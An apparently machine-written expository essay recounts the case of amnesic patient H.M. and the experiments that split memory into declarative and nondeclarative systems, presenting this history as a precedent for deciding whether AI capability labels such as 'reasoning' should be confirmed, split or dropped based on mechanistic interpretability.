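# Multiple memory systems as a precedent for dividing AI capability labels

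## Patient H.M. and the question he raised about memory

Henry Molaison (1926–2008), whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, was an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after a brain operation in 1953. Until then, most psychologists treated memory as a single faculty. Five decades of experiments with him and with people who had similar injuries led most of them to divide it into several systems that depend on different parts of the brain. This is a well-documented case in which findings about the inside of a system changed the categories people used for its behaviour. Artificial intelligence may be in a similar position, because people describe what AI models do with words such as "reasoning" and "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers can now examine some of the computations behind that behaviour.

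### The operation and what followed

H.M. began to have minor seizures at ten and major ones in his mid-teens. By twenty-seven, despite heavy medication, he could not work. William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, had been removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes in severely ill psychiatric patients, and had noticed that few of them had seizures afterwards. On 1 September 1953 he removed tissue from the same region in H.M., the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the cortex next to it. Electrodes had revealed no single place where the seizures started, and *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) described the operation as "frankly experimental".

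The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. no longer recognised the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. Brenda Milner, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal who had already seen two patients become amnesic after temporal lobe surgery, examined him in April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember the doctor he had been talking to just before he came into the room. His family later moved a few blocks along the same street, and ten months after the move he still did not know the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly. He once ate lunch in front of Milner and half an hour later could not recall having eaten.

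Much else survived the operation. H.M. scored 112 on an intelligence test, up from 104 before the surgery, and a long battery of tests showed no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on a memory scale that, like the intelligence test, has an average of about 100. He could retain new information for as long as he kept attending to it. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that he could repeat back six or seven digits, and could keep a three-digit number in mind for up to fifteen minutes using an elaborate rehearsal scheme. When his attention moved to something else, he forgot both the number and the whole episode. He forgot faces and designs, which are hard to rehearse, in under a minute.

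H.M. had lost his memory of roughly the three years before the surgery, including the death of a favourite uncle, but his early memories seemed normal. He later recognised people who had been famous before 1953 at least as well as others his age. By his seventies, he could talk about his parents but could not recount a single event involving them. Squire advises caution about that late result, because scans by then showed new damage unconnected with the surgery, and memories that H.M. could not refresh may have faded.

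Scoville and Milner also tested nine other patients who had related operations. Three were too disturbed for full testing. H.M. and the other six scored as follows.

| Patient | Tissue removed | Intelligence quotient | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | both sides, about 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| M.B. | both sides, about 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
| D.C. | both sides, about 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| A.Z. | both sides, about 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
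| M.R. | both sides, about 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | both sides, about 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | right side only, about 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

Patients who lost hippocampal tissue on both sides had memory loss, which was usually worse after larger removals, but there were exceptions. D.C. was as forgetful as H.M. after a much smaller removal, while another patient with a removal the same size as D.C.'s had only a moderate loss. Eight of the ten patients also had a serious psychiatric illness, and several had received electroshock treatment, which makes their scores hard to interpret. H.M. had neither complication, which is largely why he became the standard case.

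### Memory before 1957

The leading theory of the time gave little reason to expect a patient like H.M. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, had spent years damaging the brains of laboratory animals to find where memories are stored. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts that his work suggested the amount of cortex destroyed mattered more than its location, because different areas were equally able to store memories. Some of his contemporaries disagreed and proposed that each area stores different features of an experience. Even so, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) reports that researchers at mid-century regarded memory as closely tied to perception and intellect, and thought that no part of the brain was especially devoted to it. However, the review *Cerebral localization of higher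 functions* credits the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bechterew with the earliest report, in 1900, of a patient with severe memory loss and damage around the hippocampus.

The category had also once been broader. Squire and Wixted note that in 1881 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot counted aphasia (loss of speech) as a disorder of memory, reasoning that the patient had lost the memory of words or of the movements that produce them. Neurologists now treat aphasia as a disorder of language.

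Two older distinctions bear on what H.M. lost. In *Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James separated primary memory, which holds what has not yet left the mind, from secondary memory, which brings back what has. This closely fits H.M., who could keep a number in mind but could not recall it once he had stopped thinking about it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the second distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), arguing that knowing how to do something, such as play chess or tell a joke well, does not consist in knowing that certain statements are true. Ryle was analysing what it means to credit a person with intelligence and made no claim about the brain. His argument gave neurologists no reason to expect that an injury could take away one kind of knowledge and leave the other.

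At first, H.M.'s case seemed to make memory look more like a single faculty than it had in Lashley's work. After Scoville destroyed one region of his brain, H.M. lost his memory but kept his reasoning, perception and personality. Squire concludes from this that memory is a brain function separable from other mental abilities.

### The mirror-drawing test

The 1957 report suggested, if anything, that H.M. could no longer learn a skill. His mother had told the researchers that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving. Milner nevertheless gave him a test of hand-eye coordination and published the result in 1962.

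Milner showed H.M. a five-pointed star drawn with a double outline and asked him to trace around it in pencil, staying between the two lines. He could see the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror, which reversed left and right. People find this awkward at first and get better with practice. H.M. learned the skill over ten trials and retained it well across three days. The time he took and the number of errors he made fell both within a day and from one day to the next. At the end of the testing, he did not remember ever having done the task.

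Milner published no scores from healthy people for comparison, so her experiment showed that H.M. learned, but not whether he learned normally. Later studies of other motor tasks included comparison groups. H.M. performed worse than they did at the start and was always slower, probably because the anticonvulsant phenytoin had shrunk his cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. He still improved steadily over several days, and when researchers retested him on mirror tracing after nearly a year, he had kept all of the skill.

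In an experiment that Suzanne Corkin, a student of Milner's, published in 1965, H.M. used a stylus to trace a route through a maze by touch. He never learned the correct sequence of turns and his errors did not decrease, but he became faster. This experiment is in one respect more telling because the lost and the spared learning appeared in the same task and the same sessions, so the difference is hard to attribute to motivation or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

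For some years, Squire writes, researchers treated motor skill as a special case and assumed that the rest of memory was all one kind. That was reasonable on the evidence they had. The tasks H.M. could still learn were manual, so one could call what he had acquired a habit of movement and keep the word "memory" for everything he had lost. With only one exception, researchers could not tell what the new category should be or whether anything else belonged in it. The position weakened once amnesic patients proved able to learn skills that had little to do with movement, such as reading mirror-reversed words. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire published that result in 1980 under a title that used the philosophers' phrase "knowing how and knowing that". They called what such patients lose *declarative memory*, memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and what they keep *procedural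 memory*, which shows itself in skilled performance.

### What the surgeon removed

For almost forty years, the only account of H.M.'s injury was Scoville's estimate that he had removed tissue to about 8 cm back from the tips of the temporal lobes. Scoville and Milner warned that nobody could be sure of the exact area without a post-mortem. H.M. had no magnetic resonance scans until 1992 and 1993 because doctors had worried about the metal clips Scoville left in place. The scans showed that the removal extended a little more than 5 cm.

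H.M. died in December 2008. *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain* (Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team froze his brain and cut it into slices 70 micrometres thick over 53 continuous hours, photographing the surface before each cut. They built a three-dimensional model from 2,401 images. The lesion measured 54.5 mm on the left and 44.0 mm on the right. About 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus remained on each side, with cells that looked healthy under the microscope. The entorhinal cortex, through which information from the rest of the cortex reaches the hippocampus, was reduced to roughly 2 per cent of its normal volume on the left and 6 or 7 per cent on the right. Most of the amygdala, which lies just in front of the hippocampus and has a role in emotion, was also gone. The team found a small, previously unknown scar in the left frontal lobe, which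 Scoville may have caused when he lifted that lobe to reach the tissue beneath.

Milner and Corkin, who had both known H.M. for decades, disagreed about whether the surviving part of his hippocampus still worked. In the Los Angeles Times article *Brain of famous amnesiac “H.M.” yields new insights into memory* (2014), Milner said it might explain his vague knowledge of things he had seen repeatedly on television, such as the moon landing. Corkin, who was on the post-mortem team, doubted that it worked at all once it had lost its input. Annese and colleagues likewise suspect that losing the entorhinal cortex did more harm than losing the front of the hippocampus. *Quality Controls* describes work that complicates this view, in which monkeys that had lost just the entorhinal cortex were only mildly impaired on a test of recognising objects. A single recognition test in monkeys is an imperfect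 guide to H.M.'s amnesia, but the result counts against attributing it to the loss of any one structure.

In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) laid H.M.'s lesion over their map of nerve-fibre tracts, made from scans of 129 healthy adults. The lesion crossed tracts that run to distant areas, so some of his symptoms may reflect trouble in regions that Scoville never touched. If so, the damage that caused those symptoms was not in the regions that carry out the affected functions. The map is an average of other people's brains, so these conclusions about H.M. are inferences.

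H.M.'s lesion was large and its extent uncertain, so his case could not establish that the hippocampus in particular is necessary for memory, although people often cite him for it. That evidence came from other patients, notably R.B., whose damage was confined to one part of the hippocampus. R.B. had a moderate memory impairment, much milder than H.M.'s. Squire and Wixted conclude that hippocampal damage is enough to cause a noticeable loss and that damage to the neighbouring cortex makes it much worse. H.M.'s case also could not establish what supports learning a skill. His tracing shows only that the missing tissue is not required for it. He had also lived with epilepsy since childhood, so his brain may not have been typical even before the operation.

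His amnesia was not complete, either. In 1958 he and his parents moved to a bungalow he had never seen before the surgery. Eight years later he drew an accurate floor plan of it from memory, and he did so again in 1977, three years after moving out. The layout of a house is a fact, and H.M. could recall it on request, which does not fit well with the view that he lost the ability to learn facts but kept the ability to learn skills. He had walked through those rooms thousands of times, and perhaps people can learn facts very slowly without most of the medial temporal lobe. Or perhaps the spared tissue at the back of the region was enough. His case alone cannot show which explanation is right.

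### Constructs, kinds and mechanisms

A *construct* is an attribute that people infer from performance rather than observe directly. Memory is a construct. Milner observed that H.M. could not name his lunch and that his pencil strayed less on later trials, but one can only infer whether both observations concern the same attribute. A *mechanism* is the organised set of parts and activities that produces a given performance. The medial temporal lobe and its connections are part of the mechanism by which people recall their lunch.

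A *kind* is a category whose members have enough in common that we can expect what we learn about a few of them to hold for the rest. By 1962 researchers knew that H.M. could not retain words, stories or drawings, or recognise a test he had just taken. If memory were a kind, they should have been able to predict from these failures that he would not retain the skill of mirror drawing either, but he did. People who called motor skill an exception were trying to keep memory as a kind by excluding the member that did not fit.

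A *dissociation* occurs when damage or some other intervention impairs one performance and spares another. H.M. shows at least two. His memory quotient fell far below his intelligence quotient, and he could not remember practising mirror drawing but kept the benefit of the practice. A well-known weakness of such evidence is that it does not by itself show that there are two memory systems. Mirror drawing and recollection may use the same memory, and mirror drawing may survive an injury that wipes out recollection because it needs less of that memory.

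The usual reply is to look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A. H.M. provides one half. The other half would have to be another person, who remembers every session with the star but never gets better at tracing it. If such a person exists, mirror drawing cannot simply be the easier task. Some psychologists doubt that even a double dissociation proves there are two systems.

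### Three verdicts on a construct

A finding about mechanisms can confirm, split or eliminate a construct. It *confirms* the construct if the performances that people had grouped under one word turn out to share a mechanism, which gives them better reason to keep using the word. It *splits* the construct if the original grouped different things together, so researchers replace it with two or more constructs. It *eliminates* the construct if nothing in the system corresponds even roughly to the word, and scientists stop using it.

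H.M.'s case first supported treating memory as a distinct category and then supported dividing it. His memory was severely impaired while his intelligence was largely intact, which was evidence that memory is a real unit of some sort. If Lashley had been right in the strongest sense, and memory were spread through the cortex and inseparable from perception and thought, neuroscientists might have had little use for the word, since it would not have picked out any part of the machinery. H.M.'s improvement at mirror drawing then suggested that memory was a mixture of different things. These results are compatible, because memory can be separable from reasoning and still have separable parts. They leave open how much separation justifies a split, and the philosopher Carl Craver, among others, has questioned whether discovering two mechanisms is enough.

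The same three conclusions are possible for AI. A *capability label* is a word for what an AI system can do, such as "mathematical reasoning", and people usually attach it to a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The label names a construct, because the score records only that the model answered certain questions correctly. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers in this field can deliberately disable part of a model and see which performances fail, as Scoville did by accident with H.M. They can also specify the damage exactly, undo it, and repeat it on an identical copy, none of which was possible with H.M. Suppose that disabling one group of components ruins a model's arithmetic but not its logical deduction, although both count towards its score for "reasoning". Some people might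 treat arithmetic as a special case, as researchers once treated mirror drawing, while others might conclude that "reasoning" is two capabilities, or that the word describes nothing in the model. Most of what people call reasoning might instead fail together, which would be some evidence for the label. H.M.'s case raises the question of which response the evidence supports, and how much the history of memory research can help in choosing between them.

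## The case for several memory systems

It took many experiments to establish that people have more than one memory system. Reber (2013) describes some twenty years of findings, from patients and from parallel work in animals, about what can be learned without the medial temporal lobe. Larry Squire, Neal Cohen, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving used these findings to make the best-known arguments for dividing memory into systems, though they never fully agreed on how many there are.

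### Short-term memory without long-term memory, and the reverse

William James distinguished between what is still in mind and what has to be brought back, and this was the first division of memory to gain evidence in both directions. In an experiment published in 1966, H.M. listened to strings of digits. The experimenters repeated each string until he got it right, then added a digit. Squire and Wixted report that he managed six digits on the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same string 25 times. Healthy people first made mistakes at eight digits, but with repetition they could learn strings as long as 20. H.M.'s abrupt limit suggests that he had a normal short-term store but nothing to help him once a string was too long for it.

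In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington, neuropsychologists in London, described K.F., a man with the opposite problem to H.M.'s. K.F. had damage to the left side of his brain and could reliably repeat only one or two digits that he heard, but he learned lists of words and pairs of words about as well as healthy people. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation.

K.F. was also a problem for the leading theory of the time, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's proposal that information passes through a short-term store on its way to a long-term one. If the short-term store was the only route into long-term memory, K.F. should have learned badly. He also remembered digits better when he read them than when he heard them, so even "short-term memory" was too broad a name for what he had lost. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed replacing the short-term store with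 *working memory*. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) describes working memory as having one component for sounds, another for visual images and a third that directs attention between them.

### Skills that do not involve movement

Cohen and Squire's 1980 mirror-reading experiment addressed the puzzle of H.M.'s mirror drawing, a matter of long-term learning on which K.F.'s case had no bearing. The patients' amnesia had different causes. One patient, N.A., had been stabbed through the nostril with a miniature fencing foil, others had Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that usually follows years of heavy drinking, and others were psychiatric patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy. They learned to read mirror-reversed words as fast as a comparison group and kept the skill for at least three months, although they remembered little about the sessions or the words. This normal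 rate of learning is harder to explain by a weakened general memory than H.M.'s improvement, which was all Milner had shown.

The names for the two kinds of memory came from computer science. Squire (2020), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls that Cohen took the results to the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart, who told him that artificial intelligence researchers had recently distinguished declarative from procedural knowledge as two equally useful ways of representing information in a program. Cohen and Squire turned the distinction into a testable claim about the brain.

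Studies of larger groups later confirmed that amnesia spares skill learning in more than a few patients. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a spot on a turning disc. All 28 patients learned normally. The team also studied a patient called Boswell, who had one of the most severe losses of declarative learning on record. He acquired and kept motor skills as well as healthy people did. If skill and recollection drew on the same memory, one would expect patients with the worst recollection to learn skills worst, and Boswell did not. Squire's group found that amnesic patients could also learn an artificial grammar, in that they could judge whether strings of letters obeyed rules nobody had explained to them.

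### Priming

Skills and habits develop over many trials, and Squire doubted at first that amnesic patients could perform normally on any test of items they had met just once. He changed his mind because of *priming*, in which an earlier encounter with an item makes a person process it faster or more accurately, whether or not the person remembers the encounter. In 1970 Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz showed amnesic patients a list of words and later gave them the first three letters of each, such as MOT for MOTEL. The patients produced the words almost as often as healthy people. But other laboratories, including Squire's, tried the same method and often found that patients did badly.

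Differences in the instructions explained the conflict. In 1984 Peter Graf, Squire and George Mandler told some participants to use the three letters to recall a word from the list, and healthy people did better than the patients. They told others to say the first word that came to mind, and the two groups produced words from the list equally often. Because the printed letters were the same in both conditions, researchers could not tell from a test's materials alone which kind of memory it measured. They also had to know how people approached the test. In 1985 Graf and Schacter introduced *explicit memory* for performance that requires conscious recollection and *implicit memory* for performance that does not. They meant these terms to describe the person's experience, which left open whether one memory system or several were involved.

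Priming can last for days. Amnesic patients named pictures of objects about a tenth of a second faster if they had seen the pictures two or seven days earlier, even though they were very poor at recognising which objects they had seen. Changing the size or shading of the object reduced this advantage but barely affected declarative memory.

Priming can work with material a patient first saw after the injury, so it need not depend on reviving older knowledge, as it might with a familiar word like MOTEL. In *Intact priming of patterns despite impaired memory*, Gabrieli, Milberg and colleagues (1990) tested H.M. with new visual patterns, 33 years after his operation. He recognised them poorly, but priming helped him as much as it helped healthy people. Another patient, E.P., had even worse amnesia than H.M. after a brain infection. He did no better than chance on recognition tests but still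 showed normal priming. It is hard to see how a faint remnant of ordinary memory could produce normal priming but no measurable recognition, though defenders of a single system have proposed ways.

### From two branches to many

"Procedural" was a poor name for priming, which doesn't involve practising a procedure. It was also a poor name for classical conditioning, in which, for example, a person comes to blink at a tone that has repeatedly preceded a puff of air to the eye. According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes*, researchers had often classed both as procedural memory but gradually came to reserve that term for skills and habits. In 1988 Squire and his colleague Stuart Zola-Morgan introduced *nondeclarative memory* as an umbrella term for everything that amnesia spares. By then Squire was drawing the classification as a tree, and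 its main long-term branches are shown below.

| Kind of memory | Example | Brain structures chiefly involved |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative: events | remembering yesterday's lunch | medial temporal lobe and midline structures connected to it |
| Declarative: facts | knowing the capital of France | the same |
| Skills and habits | mirror drawing | striatum |
| Priming | naming a picture faster the second time | neocortex |
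| Simple conditioning | blinking at a tone | cerebellum |
| Emotional learning | fearing a sound that came before a shock | amygdala |
| Habituation and sensitisation | ceasing to startle at a repeated noise | reflex pathways |

The kinds of declarative memory share positive features. Squire and Wixted point out that one could ask what the kinds of memory spared in amnesia have in common apart from not being declarative, so they treat nondeclarative memory as a heading for several systems. It is not itself a single kind, because what researchers learn about priming gives them little reason to expect the same of conditioning.

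Studies of patients soon provided evidence that nondeclarative memory includes different kinds of memory. Huntington's disease destroys cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) gave people with the disease two tasks that amnesic patients perform normally. The patients with Huntington's disease had trouble learning to classify cues that predicted an outcome only some of the time, but they learned an artificial grammar.

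### Damage in the opposite direction

Until the 1990s, most of the evidence for dividing long-term memory came from amnesia, which impaired recollection and spared other kinds of memory. Three studies published between 1993 and 1996 added evidence of the reverse pattern.

Robert McDonald and Norman White published the first in 1993. They taught rats three different tasks in a maze with eight arms radiating from a central platform.

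- In one, every arm held food once, so the rat had to remember where it had already been and go elsewhere.
- In another, the experimenters confined the rat on some days in a lit arm and on others in a dark one, with food in only one of them. They later let it choose and measured where it spent its time.
- In the last, a light marked the arms with food, and the rat had to learn to enter lit arms.

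Damage to the hippocampal system impaired only the first task. Damage to the amygdala impaired only the learned preference, and damage to the dorsal striatum impaired only the habit of approaching the light. No ranking of the tasks by difficulty can explain this *triple dissociation*, because each injury impaired a different task. *Memory for spatial locations, motor responses, and objects* (1993) reported a second triple dissociation the same year. It linked the hippocampus to memory for places, the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum) to memory for the animal's own responses, and the visual cortex to memory for objects.

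The rat results depend on how the experimenter damages the hippocampal system. McDonald and White had cut the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other regions. Ferbinteanu and McDonald later compared this cut with complete removal of the hippocampus in *Dorsal/Ventral Hippocampus, Fornix, and Conditioned Place Preference*, using a task in which rats learn to prefer a place they associate with reward. Cutting the fornix improved learning and removing the hippocampus impaired it. McDonald and White's 1993 task used light and dark instead of places, so their result may stand, but cutting the fornix is not enough to show that the hippocampus isn't needed.

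The second study, *Double Dissociation Between Memory Systems Underlying Explicit and Implicit Memory* (1995) by John Gabrieli and colleagues, describes a man known as M.S., who had a lesion in the right occipital lobe, where the cortex processes vision. He remembered words normally when asked about them, but having seen a word did not help him process it when he saw it again. This loss of priming with intact recognition should not occur if amnesia spares priming only because priming is less demanding. M.S. had lost only visual priming, not implicit memory as a whole, which fits the location of his lesion.

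Work in rats and monkeys had suggested that the striatum supports habits, which animals acquire gradually from feedback. The third study, *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996), tested whether the same is true in people by comparing amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum. On each trial of a weather-forecasting game, both groups saw one, two or three cards from a set of four, guessed rain or sunshine, and learned whether they were right. In the usual design, described in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, one card goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, another goes with sunshine 75 per cent of the time, and the other two each favour one outcome by only 57 to 43. The cards can appear in 14 combinations, and the same combination can bring either outcome, so memorising individual trials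 is little use.

The amnesic patients learned to forecast normally but could say very little about the training afterwards. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but did not learn the task. They resemble the hypothetical person who remembers every session with Milner's star but never gets better at tracing it.

Later work suggests that the weather task is a less pure measure of habit learning than it seemed in 1996. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* describes the amnesic patients as unimpaired "at least during the first 50 trials", and with longer practice healthy people may begin to memorise which cards mean rain. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly at the task. She concluded that it depends on explicit processes, such as forming and testing hypotheses. If so,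 some patients with Parkinson's disease may fail because they reason less well, rather than because they have lost a system for habits. Price also found that only the patients failed a second task, which seemed to rely on implicit learning. Her results are stronger evidence against using the weather task to measure habit learning than against the existence of habit learning, and they don't explain the amnesic patients' early success.

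### Awareness and flexibility

Squire reasoned that if two kinds of memory were really different, they should differ in more than which injury destroys them. His group looked for other differences by teaching severely amnesic patients things that healthy people learn declaratively.

E.P. studied 48 three-word sentences, such as "medicine cured hiccups", in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. When the experimenters gave him the first two words, he supplied the third 18.8 per cent of the time. Healthy people reached 49.5 per cent after two sessions. To test whether his small gain came from remaining declarative memory, the experimenters replaced the middle word with a synonym, asking what medicine "relieved". E.P. got just one answer right with the new wording, while the healthy participants did almost as well as before. He was no more confident of his correct answers than of his wrong ones.

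A more striking experiment used eight pairs of objects, with one object in each pair marked "correct" underneath. Healthy people memorised the correct objects in three sessions. E.P. and another patient, G.P., took 36 and 28 sessions respectively, and more than a thousand trials each, but both reached 95 per cent correct. Neither ever recognised that he had done the task before. G.P. explained one choice by saying "It's just jumping out at me". A few days after the training ended, the experimenters put all 16 objects on the table and asked for the correct ones. Healthy people sorted 95 per cent of the objects correctly. E.P. sorted 56 per cent correctly and G.P. 50 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

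Monkeys learn this task in about 500 trials. They can still learn it after damage to the medial temporal lobe, but not after damage to a visual area called TE or to the tail of the caudate nucleus. Squire infers that monkeys learn the pairs as a habit, while healthy people memorise them. The same task can therefore rely on different memory systems depending on who is doing it, and a label attached to the task would hide that difference.

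Squire's group compared two kinds of conditioning that differ in one small feature. In *delay conditioning*, a tone starts just before a puff of air and they end together. In *trace conditioning*, the tone stops a few hundred milliseconds before the puff. Amnesic patients learned to blink at the tone at a normal rate in the delay version but did not learn in the trace version, even though they could hold information in mind for far longer than the gap. Among healthy volunteers given 120 trials, understanding of the relation between tone and puff after ten trials predicted conditioning in the trace version (a correlation of 0.49) but not in the delay version (−0.13, not significant). Squire takes this as evidence that the medial temporal lobe is needed when learning depends on awareness. Others hold that whether it is needed depends on the nature of the task, and that awareness is incidental.

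### Memory for events and memory for facts

The declarative branch may divide too. In 1972 Tulving proposed that *episodic memory*, for events a person has lived through, differs from *semantic memory*, for facts and general knowledge. In the 1980s he and his colleagues described K.C., a patient who after a head injury could not recall a single event from his life but retained much of his general knowledge. But K.C.'s brain damage was widespread, and Squire argues that such a complete loss requires injury well beyond the hippocampus.

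In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported a clearer contrast in three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The damage had occurred at birth in one, by age four in another and at age nine in the third. All three had severe amnesia for everyday life, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. The researchers concluded that episodic and semantic memory are partly separable and that only episodic memory depends fully on the hippocampus.

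"Partly" is the right word because slow learning from repetition might produce the same pattern without a second system. A pupil meets the same fact many times over years of schooling but lives through each event once. Slow learning might also explain the floor plan that H.M. drew. In addition, the injuries were early, and a child's brain may reorganise in ways an adult's cannot. In 1997 there was less evidence for the distinction between facts and events than for the one between recollection and priming, for which there were patients with each deficit.

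### What counts as a memory system

As researchers found more dissociations, they needed a rule to avoid positing a new memory system for each one. Schacter and Tulving proposed three criteria in 1994.

The first, *class inclusion*, requires a system to handle a large class of tasks, whatever their content. A patient who forgot only telephone numbers would not show that there is a telephone-number system. The second, *properties and relations*, requires that researchers be able to say what kind of information the system handles, what rules it works by, what part of the brain supports it, what it is for, and how it relates to the other systems. The third, *convergent dissociations*, requires several kinds of separation, found with different tasks, populations and techniques.

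Schacter and Tulving used these criteria to identify five systems: procedural memory, a perceptual system responsible for priming, semantic memory, primary or working memory, and episodic memory. Squire's tree groups most of the same kinds of memory differently. He places memory for facts and memory for events together as two forms of declarative memory, while Schacter and Tulving made them separate systems. The criteria did not settle that disagreement, because they do not specify how different two sets of properties have to be to count as separate systems.

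One reason to require that a system be *for* something comes from David Sherry and Schacter, who had argued in 1987 that evolution would favour separate systems where two jobs need incompatible machinery. Forming a habit means keeping what stays constant over many occasions and discarding the rest, whereas remembering an event means keeping what was particular to one occasion. It would be hard for a single mechanism to do both well. This is a reason to expect a division between habits and episodes, although it cannot show that evolution produced one.

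### Why several kinds of evidence mattered

Every result above has a weakness. The M.S. findings come from one man, Parkinson's disease affects planning and attention as well as habits, and rats cannot report what they remember. But because the weaknesses are different, someone who wants to explain the results without separate systems must find either one account that fits them all or a separate explanation for each.

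Work on priming shows how separate methods can support each other. In 1992 Squire and colleagues in St Louis scanned healthy people's brains during two tasks with word stems. Deliberate recall activated the region of the hippocampus. Priming was accompanied by reduced activity in the visual cortex at the back of the right hemisphere, as if a word took less work to process the second time. A scan cannot show that a region is necessary for a task, because the region's activity might be a by-product. But a 1995 study found that M.S., a patient with an injury to the right occipital lobe, lacked visual priming. His case alone could have reflected a peculiarity of his brain, but it matched the scans of healthy people.

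Anatomy also offers an explanation for where the memory systems separate. Visual information passes through the visual cortex before it reaches the medial temporal lobe, so changes in the visual cortex can survive the loss of that lobe. Area TE also projects to the caudate nucleus, so pictures of objects can affect behaviour by a second route.

Experiments on monkeys in the early 1980s show why a double dissociation was not enough to establish two memory systems. Zola-Morgan, Squire and Mortimer Mishkin compared large medial temporal lesions with cuts to the temporal stem, the white matter just above the hippocampus. The lesions impaired recognition of a recently seen object and spared the slow learning of visual patterns. The cuts impaired pattern learning and spared recognition. In form, this double dissociation is as good as the one between amnesia and Parkinson's disease, but Squire and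 Zola-Morgan attributed the effect of the cuts to disturbed vision rather than damage to a memory system, because the temporal stem carries the connections of a visual area. Opposite deficits indicate that two tasks depend on different things, but other evidence is needed to establish that both things are memory.

Agreement between laboratories could also mislead. For two decades researchers had failed to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia in monkeys, largely because they used tasks that monkeys can learn as habits. Mishkin seemed to succeed in 1978, with a test in which the monkey sees an object and must later choose a new one instead. Monkeys failed the test after losing both the hippocampus and the amygdala, and other laboratories found the same. But surgeons had to remove the cortex beneath those structures to reach them. *Quality Controls* recounts how Elisabeth Murray and colleagues removed that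 cortex alone and produced a severe impairment. They then used a toxin to destroy the hippocampus and amygdala while sparing the cortex, and the monkeys performed normally.

Murray concludes that the test never measured the kind of memory H.M. had lost, but Squire's group found moderate impairments on the same test after lesions that mostly spared the cortex. The dispute is about what each brain structure does and which tests measure it. It did little to weaken the broader division between recollection and habit, because studies of patients, brain scans and rats also supported that division. The control experiments might have ended twenty years of agreement if the division had depended on the monkey studies alone.

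### The classification today

The division of long-term memory into explicit and implicit, with subdivisions of each, remains standard. Finley presents it as the prevailing taxonomy and adds savings in relearning, the speed with which people relearn forgotten material, to the implicit side. The details are less settled. Some researchers regard working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active. It is unclear whether each item on the implicit side is a separate system, and remembering to do something in the future has no obvious place in the taxonomy. Dissociations are a small part of what Schacter and Tulving asked for, but Finley notes that researchers most often use them to separate systems, either in patients or in experiments where changing a variable affects one measure and not another.

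Research on infants shows that it can be difficult to decide which branch a task belongs to. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Learning to remember*, describe a 1984 proposal that babies begin with a nondeclarative system and acquire declarative memory late in their first year. Babies look longer at new pictures than at familiar ones almost from birth, so the proposal classed this preference as a form of priming. Babies can't report what they are aware of, so researchers turned to indirect tests. One test counts a task as declarative if adults with hippocampal amnesia fail it. Another checks whether performance changes with things that usually affect declarative memory, such as the length of the delay. Later studies applied both tests to the looking task, and both indicated that it is declarative.

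The first of these tests is convenient but can make the argument circular. If failure in amnesia makes a task declarative, then the finding that amnesia impairs declarative memory is true by definition and cannot support the division. Squire's experiments on flexibility and awareness matter because they identify declarative memory by features that researchers can check without knowing where the damage is. However, Finley cites Daniel Willingham and Kelly Goedert's view that taxonomies of memory are descriptive, so they can inspire theories of how memory works but cannot replace them.

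## The case for a single memory system

Some psychologists think a single memory system could produce many of the dissociations found in amnesic patients, because one test may need more memory than another or measure it more precisely. Most of them build mathematical models, which cover recognising, classifying and identifying things but not learning to blink at a tone or trace a star in a mirror.

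### Recognising a pattern and classifying it

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed people 40 patterns of dots, all distortions of one prototype pattern. The participants then judged whether new patterns belonged to the same category. Amnesic patients did this as well as healthy people but were worse at recognising patterns they had studied. Knowlton and Squire took this as evidence that people can learn categories without the system that supports recognition.

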